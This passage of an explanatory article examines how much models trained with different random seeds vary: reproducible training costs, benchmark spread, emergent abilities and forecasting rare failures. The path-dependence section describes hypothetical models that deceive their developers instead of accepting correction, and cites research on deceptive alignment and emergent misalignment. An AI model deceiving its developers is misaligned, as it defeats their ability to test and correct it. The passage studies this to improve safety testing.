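| cuDNN operations on the same setup | Summers and Dinneen | About 15% slower |
| The gradient calculation for attention | Qiang and colleagues | Up to 37.9% lower throughput in this calculation |
| Pretraining and post-training with custom routines | *DeepSeek-V4* | "Minimal" |
| Training across different kinds of hardware | Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2 times slower on six machines, 6.8 times on one |

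Qiang and colleagues recovered part of the lost speed by rearranging the work so that processors spend less time waiting for their turn to add. This made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times faster.

The figures for Open-1B understate how much reproducibility alone slows training, because they compare a reproducible run in 8-bit arithmetic with an ordinary one in 16-bit arithmetic. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower on one machine. Recording a fingerprint of the training state at every step, as Gensyn did for the released model, reduced training speed on six machines by a further 22%.

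In reinforcement learning, the text that the model generates for its own training must also repeat exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation in generated text to the number of requests that a server processes together, which changes how the GPU groups its sums. The company's first fix cut throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced this loss to about 34% and, with a project called slime, achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

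Exact repetition also helps engineers find faults. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system at ByteDance that compares two training runs operation by operation and finds the first result that differs. Once engineers control harmless nondeterminism, that mismatch is strong evidence of an error. The system has diagnosed more than twenty problems in production, including silent data corruption. Comparing loss curves is much less informative, because small errors disappear in the average.

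### Repeatable but not predictable

Fixing the order of additions removes one source of disturbances, but training can still amplify the others. Gradient descent on the double-well loss is chaotic at a learning rate of 2, yet a computer that starts from the same number and rounds the same way will always produce the same sequence. Summers and Dinneen's networks also came out the same every time unless someone changed one bit.

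Reproducible training therefore lets engineers recover a model they have already trained, but they can't use it to predict which model a slightly different run would produce. Suppose an engineer trains a model, removes one document from the data and trains it again with the same seed and exact arithmetic. If 10% of the answers change, rounding noise cannot be the cause, but the document's content may not be the cause either. Removing any other document, or flipping one bit of a starting weight, might change just as many answers. To measure the effect of the document's content, the engineer would have to repeat the comparison with several seeds and look for changes that recur.

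## What can be predicted about the model a run produces

Two runs that differ only in their seed almost always end with different weights, but some properties of the finished models vary much less than others. To find out which, researchers train many models with the same recipe and measure the spread of each property, usually as a standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the average.

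### Average loss and accuracy

Average loss is one of the most predictable properties. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports repeated runs of a model with 300 million weights, five for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two sources had independent, additive effects, varying both would have given about 0.0105. The results are consistent with either source alone being enough to separate the runs fully, although five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

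Accuracy varies more, and by different amounts on different tests. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with about 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting weights. The last column of the table gives the accuracy gap that two runs differing only in seed would exceed 5% of the time.

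| Benchmark | Questions | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Gap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 2.4 |
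| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 4.9 |

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. HellaSwag accuracy and perplexity were fairly stable, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly, even with a fixed data order.

Madaan and colleagues recommend scoring models by the probabilities they give to the answers, because this gives a much higher ratio of mean to standard deviation. On ARC-Challenge the ratio rises from 46 to 382. But most of the mean is the 25% a model would score by guessing. With that subtracted, the ratio still rises, though only from about 17 to 26.

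A difference between two recipes can be more predictable than either recipe's score. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first phase of training on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model with 3 billion weights. With three seeds, this extra phase raised average accuracy by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But its estimated effect on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single pair of runs could have shown either a gain or a loss.

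Occasionally a run produces an unusually bad model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent at each size, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had loss spikes and ended clearly worse than the rest.

### How much of the variation is sampling noise

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan argues that most of the variation in test accuracy is harmless. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

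To check whether the highest-scoring runs were better or just lucky, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Someone who trained many networks and kept the one with the highest test score would therefore gain almost no accuracy on new images.

The explanation is that the networks make nearly independent errors. Each image $i$ has its own error rate $\varepsilon_i$, the share of runs that get it wrong, but a run's mistake on one image says almost nothing about its other answers. The accuracy of a run then varies like the average of many biased coin flips, with variance

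$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. For Jordan's networks this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the measured 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points.

The result depends on the training setup. After only 4 epochs, the estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the spread on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the variance in true accuracy about fivefold. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each. The spread in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so some runs of the larger model really were better than others.

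The same reasoning applies to the ten 7-billion-weight models. If errors are independent and the mean accuracy is $p$, the standard deviation cannot exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and HumanEval all stay below this limit. MMLU exceeds it, with a spread of 0.49 points against a limit of 0.37, though ten runs could show such an excess by chance. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the spread averaged 0.87 points over training against a limit of 0.56. These runs probably differed in something that affects many answers at once, such as how answers were formatted.

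*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

### Individual answers

Independent errors make the average predictable even though individual answers are not. For one of Jordan's test images, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks gave the correct label. We can't predict whether the next network will get it right, but we know the probability to within a fraction of a percentage point.

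Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between language models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Finished models with different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this means two models choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models began by picking the same wrong answers.

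Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds give to each possible next token. The models first became more alike, then quickly diverged, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, while the smallest never did. Predictions became similar sooner and more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words that carry more meaning.

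Two models' predictions can therefore become more alike even if their weights stay far apart. But Liu and colleagues found that a tiny perturbation can change many top predictions while barely affecting the average loss.

### Unfamiliar data and abilities that come and go

Networks with similarly low loss on familiar data can behave differently on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2019 that copies of BERT with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalized. D'Amour and colleagues later called the general problem underspecification, meaning that many solutions fit the training data equally well and score about the same on the usual test.

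In Jordan's experiments with 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. A group of 50 runs would therefore usually include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point.

Some abilities appear in some runs but not in others. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each model size, and at many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

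They found a similar split in a grammar task, where networks had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure, as in English, and the other on word order. The researchers then tested each network on new sentences to see which rule it had learned. Most six-layer networks applied the English rule every time, but some never did.

To study larger models without using too much compute, Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained model with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. When they made up more than 20%, every run learned the format. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format in every run with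 the 10% mixture.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss on the task, so the split was not caused by a strict pass mark. The ordinary training losses of the same runs formed a single smooth peak instead of two groups.

This can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow, even when its probability rises only moderately. Suppose the share of runs with the ability rises from 40% to 60% between two model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of finding the ability only in the larger model and a 16% chance of finding it only in the smaller one.

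### Rare and safety-relevant behaviour

Jordan's argument does not extend to rare behaviours. If a network does something harmful on one input in 10,000, its accuracy changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. Half of all runs could produce networks with such a behaviour without visibly increasing the spread in accuracy.

An average over runs can also hide very different risks. Suppose researchers test many runs on 10,000 prompts and find harmful behaviour on 1% of them overall. Every run might misbehave on each prompt with a probability of 1%, independently of other prompts and runs. The standard deviation of the rate between runs is then only 0.1 percentage points, so testing one run gives a close estimate of the rate in the next. Alternatively, one run in ten might misbehave on 10% of prompts and the others on none. The average is still 1%, but the standard deviation is 3 percentage points,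 and nine runs in ten show no harmful behaviour when tested.

The limited direct evidence suggests that runs differ in safety. Across 150 models, Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run had more influence than the training data on which harmful requests a model failed to refuse. The data still had a large effect on how often models failed to refuse.

### Forecasting with many runs

Earlier training runs can give a good estimate of how likely an outcome is, even when nobody can predict the result of a particular run. Old weather records do the same for rain in a certain town on a certain day next year. Chaos does not prevent this, because a chaotic system can have stable statistics, as Kong and Tao's simulations of rippled losses did.

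*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* applies this approach to loss blow-up. The researchers inserted random tokens into the training data and trained with 20 seeds for each setting. In a model with 540 million weights, no run blew up when 30% of the tokens were noise, every run did at 70%, and only some did at levels in between. Deeper models were much more vulnerable, while width had little effect. In a 35-layer model, 15% of runs blew up with only 5% noise.

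The 15% comes from only 3 runs out of 20, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even if none of the 20 runs blows up, the true probability could be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would still succeed about 5% of the time. But a rough probability is often more useful than trying to predict a single run, especially near a fractal boundary, where knowing the settings more precisely barely helps.

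The same arithmetic shows how easily a small set of runs can miss a behaviour. If it is present in 10% of runs, the probability that five runs all lack it is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so a researcher with five runs would miss it 59% of the time.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
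| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |

These figures assume that the test always detects the behaviour when it is present. If the test catches it only half the time, testing five runs has a 77% chance of missing a behaviour that appears in 10% of runs. Chang and colleagues put each of the ten 7-billion-weight runs at about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU, so 29 such runs would take about 435,000 hours.

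Measurements during training can improve a forecast, but they may not reveal a run's outcome early enough to be useful. In the study of noisy data, settings in which the model's attention scores passed a certain size by step 1,000 were at risk of blow-up. This threshold identifies risky settings, but not which runs in those settings will fail.

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict how individual runs would end. They used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. The two bad runs moved through these states in an unusual order before their accuracy fell. A formula based on the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy. A fit this close is not very surprising with only ten runs, two of them extreme. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to give a reliable prediction.

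### Path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about how much the history of a run affects the model it produces. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training.

They illustrate high path dependence with features that help or exclude each other. Suppose a network that learns feature A early will later learn C, one that learns B early will later learn D, and C and D cannot coexist. If C makes a model accept correction and D makes it deceive its developers, chance differences early in training determine which kind of model results. With low path dependence, a more powerful feature might replace either C or D late in training, so the early difference would not affect the final model.

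What a safety test can establish depends on whether chance events early in training determine what a model learns. If they do, a test of one run is a weaker guide to the next, but a test halfway through a run may be a good guide to how that run will end. If training instead reliably finds the same solution, one finished run is a good guide to another, but a test halfway through may miss later changes. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers both possibilities separately because researchers understand so little about which solutions training tends to find.

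Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether consistency within a run and consistency between runs move in opposite directions. The *PolyPythias* models provide a small test. After 10,000 steps, 7% of the way through training, their answers agreed with their own final answers at a kappa of about 0.5, the same as the agreement between finished models with different seeds. A checkpoint that early therefore predicted a model's final answers about as well as another finished model did, and later checkpoints predicted them better.

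Commenters replying to Hebbar and Hubinger disagreed about what "path dependence" means. One expected almost none in most current architectures, because researchers can replicate each other's results. Another responded with the example of a small network trained on toy data. Penalizing large weights for the first 100 steps changed the network's boundary between two classes, and the new boundary was still there 5,000 steps after the penalty ended.

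The first commenter accepted that a deliberate intervention could do this, but would not call it path dependence if ordinary random variation almost never led to the same result. Both commenters can be right about the facts, because nearly all random starts may lead to one kind of model even though a simple change to early training reliably leads to another.

Other commenters thought path dependence would vary with the property or the training method. One expected loss to be much less path dependent than specific behaviours, which fits the later evidence from repeated runs. Another noted that induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, form at about the same point in training across many model sizes. A third expected path dependence to matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour affects the data it learns from.

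*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some evidence for low path dependence in one kind of fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly much more broadly. The researchers tried different learning schedules to reach a better-behaved model with a similar or lower training loss. They did not find one, though one may still exist. They also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would behave afterwards.

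Chaos in the weights cannot settle whether a model's behaviour depends on the path training takes. In Liang and Montúfar's factoring problem, the final weights are sensitive to the path, but the function they compute is not. Behaviour can also depend on the path without chaos. On the double-well loss at a small learning rate, the side of the crest where training starts determines which minimum it reaches, but a tiny change to the starting point affects the outcome only right at the crest.

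A Lyapunov exponent measures how training responds to tiny changes, but much of the alignment debate concerns larger ones, such as a different training method or a deliberate intervention. To test path dependence directly, researchers would have to change early training in a controlled way, repeat each version with many seeds, and compare how the finished models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Pilot runs, retraining and final tests

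Engineers usually test a training recipe on small models before training a large one. These pilot runs are most useful for predicting properties that vary little between seeds and change smoothly with size. In the *PolyPythias* models, the amount of linguistic information researchers could read from a model's internal signals followed nearly the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99.

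Pilot runs are less reliable for abilities that split runs into distinct groups, because the split may not exist in a small model. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar task, nearly all three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and a few scored zero. Running several pilots at each of several sizes would better show how the probability of each outcome changes with model size.

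Retraining a model draws a new run from the same distribution unless the seed is fixed and the arithmetic repeats exactly. The new model will probably have almost the same average loss, but a rare behaviour may appear or disappear. Training several models and keeping the best one helps only if that model is actually better than the others, which engineers can check by testing it on questions they did not use to choose it.

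A test of the final model gives information that pilots cannot. Suppose a dangerous behaviour is present in 10% of runs, and a test detects it in 80% of the models that have it. If that 10% is already well established, five clean pilots leave the risk for the next run at 10%. If the next run itself passes the test, its risk falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

The test may still miss the behaviour if it appears only on inputs unlike those in the test. The result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so engineers need to repeat the test after any further training.
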